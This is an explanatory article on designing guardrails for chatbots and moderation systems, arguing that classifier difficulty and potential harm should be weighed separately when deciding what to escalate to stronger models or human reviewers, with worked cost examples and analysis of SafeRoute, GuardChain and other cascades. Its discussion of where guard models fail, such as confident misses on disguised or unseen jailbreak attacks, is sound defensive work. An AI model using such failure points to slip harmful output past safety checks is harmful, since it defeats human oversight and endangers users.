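# Why classification difficulty and potential harm should be separate axes in guardrails

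## What a guardrail decides, and the two questions it has to answer

A guardrail is a system around an AI model or an online platform that allows content, blocks it, or sends it for further review. Chatbot companies use guardrails on users' messages and the model's replies. Social networks use them on posts, comments and videos, which are too many for people to review. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the European Union in the second half of 2025, and its automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating material without human review.

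Most guardrails are built around a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a prompt, a response or a post is harmful. The guard model is often itself a language model. It outputs a number, and the guardrail's operator decides what should happen at each value.

### One message on its way through

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to mix into the food of a neighbour's dog so that it stops barking at night. The user may want a mild sedative from a vet, or may want the dog dead. Before the chatbot answers, the guard model processes the message. Many guard models produce the word "safe" or "unsafe" as their first output, and behind each of the two words stands a raw score, called a logit. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable guardrail platform, gives the usual way of turning the two logits into a probability:

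p(unsafe) = exp(logit of "unsafe") / [exp(logit of "safe") + exp(logit of "unsafe")]

With a logit of 1.0 for "safe" and 0.2 for "unsafe", the dog question gets a probability of 0.31 for "unsafe". The guardrail blocks any message whose probability reaches the threshold the operator has chosen, so it would block this question at a threshold of 0.3 but pass it to the chatbot at 0.5. A lower threshold stops more harmful messages and also more harmless ones.

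The guardrail can also escalate an item, passing it to a stronger model or a person before the final decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for prompts in Bangla, has an explicit rule for each outcome. It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise it computes an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the highest label probability, and sends the prompt to review if that score is at least 0.45. It allows the rest. If the dog question gets 0.31 for unsafe, 0.29 for sensitive but safe, and 0.40 for safe, the unsafe probability is too low for a refusal, but the uncertainty is 0.60, so the question goes to review. The rule does not include any measure of the harm a wrong decision would do.

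### Why second looks are scarce

A guardrail that sent every item to its best judge would be too slow and too expensive. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system, sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of guard-model calls, because users notice anything much longer. Guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict miss that target by a wide margin. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) measured about 10 seconds per verdict for one such model on a single graphics processor, against 68 milliseconds for a guard that gives its verdict in one pass. The gap is smaller among guards that handle only text, where *RealGuard* (2026) reports verdicts in 27 to 57 milliseconds, 13 to 16 times faster than a reasoning guard. The delay matters most when the guard screens a chatbot's answer, because it has to keep up with text already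 appearing on the user's screen.

Computing power costs money too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing in some of the company's launches. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning model reviews. It also sometimes lets the slower model run in the background and intervene afterwards, so the user doesn't have to wait but may already have received a harmful answer.

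Human reviewers are the scarcest resource. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators building a moderation test set labelled roughly 25 items an hour from scratch and 90 an hour when they corrected a language model's draft labels. Live review may be faster than careful annotation, but at those rates a service that escalated only 1% of a million daily messages would need between 111 and 400 hours of human work a day.

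The common answer is a cascade, a chain of classifiers in which one that uses little compute checks everything and one that uses more checks only what is escalated. Designers disagree about which cases to escalate. *PGuard* (2026) scores all traffic with a low-compute first stage and escalates whatever that stage flags as unsafe. Na would escalate the cases in which the guard has low confidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) runs a small model on every request, followed by a model five times larger and then by people, and escalates "uncertain or high-risk cases", so meeting either of two different criteria is enough.

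### Difficulty and severity

An operator who can recheck only some verdicts has to ask how likely each one is to be wrong and what happens if it is. The first question is about the item's difficulty, meaning how likely a given classifier is to misjudge it. The second is about its severity, or potential harm, meaning how much harm follows if a harmful item gets through. Everyday examples exist for all four combinations of high and low difficulty and severity.

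| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to judge | A joke about a nationality that some readers find insulting and others affectionate | A question about growing a bacterium that could come from a student or from a poisoner |
| Easy to judge | The same diet-pill link, posted 500 times | "I am going to kill you tonight", sent to a named person |

If a guardrail escalates cases by difficulty alone, reviewers see the joke and the laboratory question, while the guard model handles the spam and the death threat on its own. That is sensible for spam. The model will also flag nearly every death threat, but when it misses one, no reviewer sees it and someone may die. If the guardrail escalates by severity alone, reviewers spend their time confirming threats that the model has already blocked correctly.

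The field's vocabulary makes difficulty and potential harm easy to confuse. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes "escalating high-risk cases" to human moderators. Here "high-risk" refers to difficulty, because these are the cases a language model is likely to get wrong. The paper's cost calculation applies the same penalty to every mistake.

### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

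The 0.31 for the dog question is a likelihood, the estimated probability that an item is harmful or breaks the rules. It doesn't measure difficulty or severity. Products often present this number as a risk score, but the EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A likelihood supplies at most the probability. The content filters from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grade text from NONE to HIGH. HIGH for hate means that the text is very probably hateful, so a petty slur and a call for a massacre can both be graded HIGH.

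Likelihood also differs from difficulty. A guard with two labels outputs the more probable one, and that label's probability is its confidence. A likelihood of 0.97 therefore yields "unsafe" with 97% confidence, while a likelihood of 0.03 yields "safe" with the same confidence. The chance of error implied by the guard's probabilities is highest at 0.5, where the two labels are equally probable, and falls as likelihood approaches 0 or 1. The diet-pill link and the death threat may both have a likelihood of 0.97, in which case they are equally difficult and differ only in severity.

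Confidence is the classifier's estimate of its chance of being right, whereas difficulty concerns how often it actually errs. The two agree if the classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Even rough calibration makes confidence a useful guide to difficulty. When Na set aside the half of the cases in which the guard was least confident, the error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on the whole set. But guard models are often overconfident, and a system that escalates only uncertain cases will miss a harmful item that the guard calls safe with high confidence.

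### How researchers count the errors

Suppose a guard screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120 messages, 80 harmful and 40 harmless, and lets the other 20 harmful messages through.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless messages that the guard flags | 40 / 900 | 4.4% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful messages that the guard lets through | 20 / 100 | 20% |
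| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 80 / 120 | 67% |
| Recall | Share of harmful messages that the guard flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) | 0.73 |

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful content is. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same guard would catch 8 of them and raise about 44 false alarms, so its precision would drop to 15%. Precision also doesn't measure how much harmful content a guard misses. TikTok has said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were correct, but this is a precision figure, and the system could still have missed any number of harmful videos.

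The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The guard above gave 1,000 verdicts and got 940 right. Suppose it had 98% confidence in 800 of them and got 768 right, or 96%, a gap of 2 points. It had 90% confidence in the other 200 and got 172 right, or 86%, a gap of 4 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 points.

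A guard can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Hu's *Safety-Flag* (July 2026) compared several language models on the same set of items, about half of them harmful, from seven public safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, even though it had the lowest ECE, and so the best average calibration, of the five models in the main ranking.

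All these measures count a missed insult and a missed bomb recipe equally. Hu also multiplies the miss rate by a cost ratio, which sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the ratio is 10, OLMo has the lowest weighted error, at 0.15 per item against 0.19 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. At a ratio of 100, the formula gives 0.64 for OLMo and 0.27 for Qwen. Which model is better depends on how bad the misses are, and a single ratio for all harms cannot reflect that some are a nuisance and others fatal.

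### What changes with the guard, and what does not

How hard an item is to classify depends on the classifier. One item in Hu's comparison argues, without using a slur, for keeping disabled children out of public schools. OLMo let it through, while Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it. A company that replaces its guard model therefore gets a new set of hard items. Some content stays hard no matter who or what judges it, because people disagree about it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

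The severity of content does not depend on the guard, so a working recipe for a nerve agent is as dangerous under a good classifier as under a poor one. But somebody has to decide how much harm is too much. Ding and colleagues sort content into five tiers, from benign to extreme, and apply three policies. The strict policy accepts only the benign tier, while the loose one accepts everything up to moderate, so the same text can be a violation on one platform and acceptable on another. The choice of policy also affects how difficult the content is to classify. Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard model, lost 19.2% of its F1 score on prompts between the strict policy and the loose one, even though the researchers had retuned its threshold for each.

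Difficulty and severity are separate, but they can still be correlated. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 988 chatbot responses by severity and measured how many of the harmful ones each guard caught. Llama Guard 3 detected 10% at the mildest level, 46% at the next, then 77%, and 75% at the most severe. Their own model rose from 19% to 97% across the same levels. Mild harm was the hardest to detect in that test set, perhaps partly because other policies would not count the mildest level as harmful. If live traffic looked the same, escalating items by difficulty would fill the review queue with minor cases. But language models generated the test responses, and nobody was trying to hide anything. People who want help with something terrible have good reason to disguise the request, and when they do, the most severe items may also be among the hardest to detect.

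## When an item is worth a second look: the rule worked out with numbers

An operator can combine difficulty and severity by comparing the loss from deciding now with the loss from looking again. The calculation uses four numbers. The probability that the item is harmful is p. M is the loss from a miss, and it represents severity. F is the loss from a false alarm, when the guardrail blocks something harmless. The loss from the review itself, including the delay, is r. We assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

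If the guardrail allows the item, the expected cost is pM. If it blocks the item, the expected cost is (1 − p)F. A guardrail working alone should choose the cheaper of the two, and a perfect review replaces that cost with r. The operator should therefore escalate when

min(pM, (1 − p)F) > r

The question about the neighbour's dog has a likelihood of 0.31. Suppose that a dead dog is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, so F = 1 and M = 20, and that a review adds a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is 6.2 for allowing the question and 0.69 for blocking it. Without a reviewer, the guardrail should block the question, even though it is probably innocent. With one, it should escalate, which reduces the expected loss by another 0.59.

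A review is worth most at the likelihood where allowing and blocking cost the same, because on either side of that point one of the automatic choices gets cheaper. Setting pM equal to (1 − p)F gives

p* = F / (F + M)

The same p* is the best cut-off for blocking. It is 0.5 when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 0.001 when a miss is 1,000 times as bad. With F = 1 and r = 0.1, severity has the following effect.

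| Cost of a miss (M) | p* | Expected cost at p* without review | A review pays if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0.01 and 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0001 and 0.9 |

In the bottom row, the item most worth reviewing is one that the guard calls safe with 99.9% confidence.

When M equals F, the left side of the rule becomes F times min(p, 1 − p), where min(p, 1 − p) is 1 minus the guard's confidence. Ranking items by this value puts the least confident verdicts first, so uncertainty-based escalation is the special case in which all mistakes are equally bad. Bachar and colleagues work with that case and treat a review as about 0.64 times as bad as an undetected error. A review is then worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. A well-calibrated guard with two labels would never give such a verdict, because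 it would have output the other label.

Every value in the table's third column is below 1, the loss F from a false alarm. As long as the guardrail blocks at p*, a review cannot reduce the expected loss by more than F, however severe the harm, because the guardrail can always block instead. An operator that loses less from a refusal than from a review should therefore never escalate anything.

### Chow's reject option and Elkan's cut-off

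Both parts of the rule are decades old. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out that a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer when the probability of its most probable class is below a threshold set by the relative losses from an error and a rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the version for unequal losses, in which the system rejects an item if every label has a higher expected loss than rejecting it. With two labels, this is the escalation rule above.

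Many operators cannot put a price on a review but know how many reviewers they employ. Franc and colleagues proved that these operators also do best by ranking items by expected loss and reviewing from the top until capacity runs out, so they don't need to know r. The result also holds for a classifier with a badly chosen cut-off, as long as the ranking uses the expected loss of the label the classifier gives. The paper calls any score that produces this order a "proper uncertainty score". The name is unfortunate because the score also reflects how bad each mistake would be, and ranking by a guard's confidence alone generally gives a different order once some mistakes are worse than others.

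The blocking cut-off comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which recommends the decision with the lowest expected cost, even when another class is more probable. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it is just over 2%.

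The bank knows the size of the payment, but a chat message has no price attached. Guardrail operators usually have to estimate both the costs and the probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, a message to a data-mining newsletter, points to a paper written with Bianca Zadrozny for this situation.

Guardrail operators can also get the accounting wrong by counting every blocked attack as harm prevented and every missed attack as harm done, which doubles M. Elkan criticises a similar mistake in a public dataset on German loans, whose cost table charged 1 for turning down a good customer and nothing for turning down a bad one. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal, but the table treated a forgone profit as a loss.

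### A thousand reviews and three groups of messages

Suppose a service can review 1,000 of 3,000 messages that might need it. Each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm in every group, and the guardrail blocks anything with a likelihood above 0.5. Group A is 1,000 disputed insults. Group B is 1,000 questions about which household medicines are deadly together, and one in fifty comes from someone who wants to poison a relative. Group C is 1,000 homework questions about pathogens, almost all from students.

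| Group | Likelihood (p) | Cost of a miss (M) | Expected cost per message | Saved by reviewing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: disputed insults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| B: medicine questions | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| C: pathogen homework | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

If the service ranks by uncertainty, it reviews the insults, where the guard's confidence is only 50%, compared with 98% for the medicine questions and 99.999% for the homework. Those reviews save 500. If it ranks by severity alone, it reviews the homework, with about a 1% chance of finding even one dangerous message among the thousand. Those reviews save 100. If it ranks by expected harm, it reviews the medicine questions and saves 20,000.

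The rule multiplies two separate inputs, severity and likelihood. A missed message in group C does ten times as much harm as one in group B but is 2,000 times less likely, so its product is 200 times smaller.

### Letting the blocking cut-off move

Much of that 20,000 comes from a poor cut-off. The guardrail was allowing medicine questions at an expected loss of 20 each, when refusing them would have meant a loss of about 1 each. If the cut-off depends on severity, it drops to about 0.001 for group B, and the guardrail blocks all 1,000 questions, which stops the 20 poisoners but wrongly refuses 980 other people.

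Reviewing group B can now prevent only the loss from those refusals, which is 980. Reviewing the insults (group A) is still worth 500 and reviewing the homework 100, so B still ranks first, but it is now worth about twice as much as A instead of 40 times as much. Across all three groups, the expected loss without reviews falls from 20,600 to 1,580. An operator with no reviewers could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing cut-offs according to severity.

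The reviewers' job also changes. With the fixed cut-off, they look for the 20 dangerous questions among those the guardrail would have answered, while with the moving one they allow 980 harmless questions it would have refused. The value of doing so depends on F, the harm done by refusing a harmless question. If many of the people asking are parents whose child has just opened the medicine cabinet, F might be 10, and reviewing group B would prevent 9,800 units of harm. If F were more than about 20.4, the guardrail would do better to answer every question in group B when no reviewer was free.

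Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tried this kind of ranking on 142,658 public comments, treating the share of human raters who called each comment toxic as the true probability of harm. Yadav assigned a loss of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review, so the best cut-off for blocking was a probability of one in six. At that probability, an automatic decision has an expected loss of 0.83, and a review reduces it by 0.33. At a probability of 0.5, blocking has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review, so escalating the most evenly disputed comments gains nothing.

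A cheap commercial classifier scored the comments, and Yadav compared several orders for escalating them to review. The comparison used each order's cost, averaged over every possible split between automatic decisions and review.

| Order of escalation | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.417 |
| Raw confidence, lowest first | 0.504 |
| Expected cost of the automatic decision | 0.505 |
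| Random | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated confidence, lowest first | 0.554 |

Ranking by expected cost closed about a third of the gap between random order and perfect knowledge. Ranking by calibrated uncertainty was slightly worse than random. Ranking by raw, uncalibrated confidence did as well as the full rule, but Yadav traces this to a coincidence, so it is not good evidence for uncertainty-based escalation. The classifier overestimated toxicity so much that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a real likelihood of 0.24, not far from the best cut-off of 0.167. The least confident verdicts therefore happened to fall near that cut-off. With different costs or a recalibrated classifier, raw confidence could stop working as well.

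Yadav also varied the penalties and compared raw confidence with a measure of how undecided the classifier was on six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult. The second measure was better at finding comments that divided the raters, but using it to decide what to escalate gave a lower overall penalty only when a miss carried twice the penalty of a false alarm. Raw confidence did so in all 12 settings where a miss carried at least three times the penalty.

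Every comment in a given run had the same M, so the experiment tests at what likelihood a review is most useful, but not whether a system can rank mild harms against severe ones.

### When the likelihood is wrong

Suppose the classifier assigns the medicine questions a likelihood of 0.0001, although the true rate is still 2%. The apparent expected harm of each question falls from 20 to 0.1, the same as for the homework and lower than for the insults. The reviewers therefore check the insults and prevent harm of 500, while all 20 poisoners receive an answer, resulting in harm of 20,000.

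Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because 0.0001 is also below group B's cut-off of 0.001. Both protections rely on the same wrong probability, so they fail together. Escalating by uncertainty fails too, because the guard now rates these questions as safe with 99.99% confidence.

Only a large error would put group A ahead of group B. The reported likelihood would have to drop below 0.0005, one fortieth of the true rate. The later evidence on guard models that are confident but wrong is relevant to how often errors this large occur.

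*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested the idea on remote-sensing images. An operator could likewise lower the threshold for poisoning questions, but only after discovering that the guard underrates them.

Suppose half the examples in a guard's training set were harmful, but only 1% of live traffic is. The guard's probabilities will be too high, but the operator can correct them with a theorem from Elkan's paper. If harmful messages in live traffic resemble those in the training set, the operator divides the odds by 99. The dog question's probability drops from 0.31 to about 0.0045. Allowing it then has an expected cost of 0.09, less than the 0.1 cost of a review, so the guardrail should answer.

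Corrections like this matter more under the escalation rule than under uncertainty-based escalation. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a guard's logits by a constant. As Hu points out, this doesn't change how items rank by confidence, so the operator of an uncertainty queue would review the same items as before. An expected-harm queue ranks each item by its probability multiplied by its M, so the same correction can move one group ahead of another.

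The operator can also reserve some reviews for severe subjects, whatever the reported likelihood. At the true rate of 2%, reviewers who read 100 randomly chosen medicine questions have an 87% chance of finding at least one poisoner. At the reported rate, the chance would be 1%, so finding even one would be strong evidence that the classifier was wrong. Those 100 reviews would otherwise go to the insults, where they would produce savings of 50.

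### When the reviewer is wrong

Because real reviewers make mistakes, the value of a review is the chance that it corrects an error, times the harm that error would cause, minus r. If reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, the operator also has to subtract the harm from those mistakes.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that, for a fixed model and a limited number of human decisions, the best policy likewise sends people the items on which the model's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most. It never sends them an item on which they would do worse than the model, even if they have time to review more. The comparison has to use people's errors on each item, because experts with a low average error can still disagree on some items.

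Disputed insults are a likely example, because they are hard for both the guard and human reviewers to classify. If reviewers get 30% of them wrong, reviewing group A saves 200 instead of 500.

For group B, whether review helps depends on what the guardrail would do without it. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the poisoners and wrongly refuse 5% of the innocent. With the fixed cut-off, the guardrail would have answered everyone. The reviewers stop 18 of the 20 poisoners and refuse 49 harmless questions, which reduces the total loss by 17,951. With the moving cut-off, the guardrail would have refused everyone. The same reviewers let 931 harmless questions through, which reduces the loss by 931, but they also let two poisoners through, which adds 2,000. Review therefore increases the total loss by 1,069.

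In this example, review improves on blanket refusal only if reviewers miss fewer than about 5% of the poisoners. An operator therefore needs to know how often reviewers miss severe cases, but these are often too rare to measure this well. A related difficulty is that nobody knows in advance whether the model or the person will be right about a new item in a live system, so Okati and colleagues train a second model to predict which items should go to people.

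### How precisely severity has to be known

A natural objection is that the rule seems to require more precision than moral judgments have, because nobody can say whether answering a poisoner is 300, 1,000 or 5,000 times as bad as refusing a worried parent.

The rule depends only on the ratios between costs because, as Elkan notes, multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision. These ratios can be rough. In the example with the fixed cut-off, group B stays ahead of group A until B's M falls from 1,000 to 25, and group C overtakes B only if C's M rises from 10,000 to 2 million. An operator who misjudged either figure by a factor of ten would still review the same thousand messages.

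Slightly misplacing the boundary also makes little difference, because reviewing either group saves about the same amount near the point where their ranking switches. If M for the medicine questions were really 20, reviewing them would save 400, while reviewing the insults would have saved 500.

These margins apply to the product of likelihood and severity, so errors in the two can multiply. If the classifier underestimates B's likelihood by a factor of eight and the operator underestimates its severity by a factor of five, the combined error equals the entire forty-fold margin.

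With the moving cut-off, the ranking of B over A is even less sensitive to severity. The medicine questions stay ahead of the insults for any M above 25, however large. The ranking is now sensitive to the harm of a false alarm, because reviewing group B prevents only wrongful refusals. If the harm of refusing a medicine question were 0.5 instead of 1, the insults would move ahead. An operator in this position should spend less time debating how bad a poisoning is and more time finding out what happens to the people it turns away.

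A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can also be enough for choosing a guard model. In Hu's comparison, with 1% of traffic harmful, OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen2.5-32B up to a ratio of a little under 20, and Qwen has the lower loss above it. An operator who is sure that a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm can choose Qwen without settling on an exact figure.

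Escalating by uncertainty alone still relies on an estimate of severity, because it amounts to setting M equal to F for every item. It treats missing a poisoner's question as no worse than missing a borderline insult. Few people would defend that estimate if they saw it written down, and it is much further off than a rough guess of 300 or 5,000.

The objection is stronger for extreme harms. Suppose the worst outcome of a pathogen question is an epidemic, and the operator raises M for group C from 10,000 to 10 million. With the fixed cut-off, each homework question now has an expected harm of 100, and the group goes to the top of the queue. That result depends on a likelihood of one in 100,000, which is almost impossible to check. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 such questions without finding a harmful one to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. With the moving cut-off,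 the guardrail would refuse all 1,000 students unless a reviewer cleared them. For subjects like this, the operator has to use expert judgment to set a policy for the whole subject, because there is too little data to estimate p reliably for each message.

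## SafeRoute and other cascades that escalate hard inputs

Several research groups have built cascades of guard models that escalate inputs by difficulty, regardless of severity. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition of difficulty. It combines two of Meta's guard models, Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, which have about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both can judge a prompt alone or together with a chatbot's response. The small model checks every item, and a router then decides which items the large model should judge instead.

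### How SafeRoute learns what is hard

To create training data for the router, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on WildGuardMix, a public labeled dataset. They called an item "hard" if the small guard got it wrong and the large one got it right, and "easy" otherwise. In one hard item, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the chatbot suggests closets and dumpsters. The small guard flagged the exchange as harmful, while the large one correctly passed it.

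The router is a three-layer neural network. Its input is the small model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which that model computes its verdict, so routing takes very little extra computation. The router outputs a score between 0 and 1, and if the score is above 0.5, the large model's verdict replaces the small model's.

Hard items are rare, so SafeRoute used another language model to write seven paraphrases of each example and trained its router on roughly equal numbers of hard and easy items. As a result, the router's scores overstate the chance that the large model will help. If 5% of live items are hard, Elkan's correction turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of about 0.05. In effect, the router escalates any item with more than about a 5% chance of benefiting, which helps explain why it sent a fifth of all items to the large model.

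### Most of the hard items are false alarms

Lee and colleagues have since corrected their results because their code gave the small model wrongly formatted prompts during training. The corrected figures below are for the WildGuardMix test set of 1,689 chatbot responses, 282 of them harmful. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
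|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.670 | 89 | 95 |
| Large model alone | 0.825 | 0.621 | 0.709 | 37 | 107 |
| SafeRoute | 0.843 | 0.645 | 0.731 | 34 | 100 |
| Perfect router | 0.905 | 0.741 | 0.815 | 22 | 73 |

The perfect router is hypothetical, since it needs to know the correct answers. It would use the large model on only 5.27% of the items and still beat the large model alone, because it keeps the small model's verdict on items that the large model gets wrong. The same rates show how many items fall under each combination of right and wrong verdicts.

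| Small model | Large model | SafeRoute's label | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Easy | 153 | 1,303 |
| Right | Wrong | Easy | 34 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Hard | 22 | 67 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Easy | 73 | 22 |

The bottom row contains 73 harmful responses, 26% of the total, that neither model catches and that count as easy under SafeRoute's definition. That definition makes sense in a cascade of two models, because the large model would only repeat the mistake. It would be a bad definition for a guardrail with human reviewers behind the large model. Reviewers could help most with those 73 responses, but the router is trained to leave them with the small model, which lets them through.

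The third row shows that 67 of the 89 hard items are harmless responses that the small model would have blocked, so finding hard items mostly means finding false alarms. SafeRoute's results reflect this. Compared with the small model alone, it reduced false alarms from 89 to 34 but increased misses from 95 to 100. This counts as an improvement both under SafeRoute's training, which treats every routing mistake as equally bad, and under F1, which doesn't measure severity.

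An operator might disagree, because avoiding 55 false alarms while adding 5 misses is a good trade only if a miss is less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure depends on how common harmful content is. If 1% of items were harmful instead of 17%, SafeRoute would avoid many more false alarms for each added miss, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 210. SafeRoute would then be a clear gain for a service that mainly worries about insults. A service that considers missing a poisoner's request 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal would still do better with the small model alone.

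The increase in misses depends on the benchmark and the large model. On HarmBench, a set of deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, SafeRoute missed about 28 of 273 harmful items, while the small model missed 39. Recall also rose on two other benchmarks, and on WildGuardMix it rose to 0.710 with IBM's Granite Guardian as the large model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard flags less than the small model on WildGuardMix, so deferring to it there lowers recall somewhat. An operator could lower the large model's blocking threshold, but would then have to relabel SafeRoute's training data, because the labels for hard items depend on both models' verdicts.

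### Why perfect calibration would not be enough

A simpler method is to escalate whatever the small model is unsure about. Lee and colleagues tested this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the two labels are equally probable. They escalated items with entropy above 0.5, which corresponds to confidence below about 89%. They scored each method by routing F1, which measures how well it picks out the hard items. Across six benchmarks, SafeRoute averaged 0.505 and the entropy method averaged 0.346.

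Better calibration did not close the gap, because the small model's confidence does not show whether the large model would correct its mistakes. Suppose the small model judges 100 disputed insults and 100 questions about violent video games, all with 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, so it gets 30 wrong in each group. The large model gets all the game questions right but makes the same 30 mistakes on the insults. Escalation therefore corrects 30 errors on the game questions and none on the insults, even though the small model was equally confident about both groups.

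The reduction in the error rate from escalating a group of items is

P(small wrong, large right) − P(small right, large wrong)

The accuracy gained by escalating inputs to the large model equals the small model's error rate minus the large model's. Calibration provides only the small model's rate. Across the whole WildGuardMix test set, switching to the large model would correct 89 errors and introduce 49 new ones, a net gain of 40.

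SafeRoute's router can learn from its training labels which kinds of input the large model tended to get right, though it never receives the large model's output. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router the large model's hidden state, which improved the router's accuracy but made the system slower than running the large model on everything.

They also prove that if a share e of items goes to the wrong model, the average loss exceeds that of a perfect router by at most D√e, where D is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' losses. Halving this bound requires cutting routing errors to a quarter. The proof would also work for losses weighted by severity, but a few extremely harmful items could then make D so large that the bound would be of little use.

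### Cascades that escalate on low confidence

Most of the other designs have no trained router and escalate an input when the first guard's confidence is low. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested 18 guard models on 10 benchmarks. The models' calibration errors ranged from 6% to 28%, and standard corrections brought most of them below 2.5%. After correction, a cascade from a guard with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

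This result is compatible with SafeRoute's, because a cascade based on confidence can match the large model's overall accuracy by escalating many inputs, even if escalation doesn't improve the classification of many of them. In Lee and colleagues' test on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, such a cascade with temperature scaling reached an F1 of 0.483, almost the same as the large model's 0.485, but took 82% as long. SafeRoute reached 0.504 in half the time. Temperature scaling had moved the small model's probabilities closer to 0.5, so more inputs crossed the fixed entropy threshold and were escalated.

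Calibration makes a threshold more dependable on new data. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold at which its guard would decide at least 80% of development examples without help. On other test sets, the calibrated guard decided about three-quarters of examples without help, compared with about two-fifths for a version without calibration training. A confidence threshold also needs a first guard whose scores vary. Na found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, so a threshold could separate very few of them.

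#### GuardChain: a fixed margin around the boundary

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, which detects jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A list of text patterns catches obvious attacks. A classifier that runs on an ordinary processor then scores the remaining prompts using word and character frequencies. GuardChain blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one below 0.35, and sends anything in between to a small neural network on a graphics processor. The classifier costs an estimated $2.77 per million requests and the neural network $6.80.

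On familiar kinds of attack, only 1.9% of prompts reached the neural network. The full cascade had an F1 of 0.911, lower than the classifier's 0.968 alone, and most of that loss came from the list of text patterns. A more serious problem was that the classifier called 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72.2%) harmless when they came from five sources it had not seen in training. Majhi and colleagues write that the classifier was confident enough in all of these verdicts to avoid escalation, but their counts show that the neural network later caught 397 of the attacks, leaving 1,910 misses. The neural network missed only about 80 attacks when it judged every prompt, so at least 1,800 of the 1,910 must never have reached it.

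The same margin failed in the opposite way on toxic comments, where GuardChain escalated 99.5% of the samples. That classifier's best cut-off was 0.15, not 0.5, and a margin of 0.15 on either side covers every score from 0 to 0.30. Most comments are harmless and score low, so nearly all of them fell within that range.

Operators who choose cut-offs by severity would run into this problem too. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is about 0.001, and GuardChain's margin would escalate every prompt scoring from 0 to 0.151 and block the rest. In the same case, the cost rule in the previous section would escalate prompts scoring from 0.0001 to 0.9. It skips prompts that are almost certainly harmless and escalates suspicious ones that the fixed margin would block.

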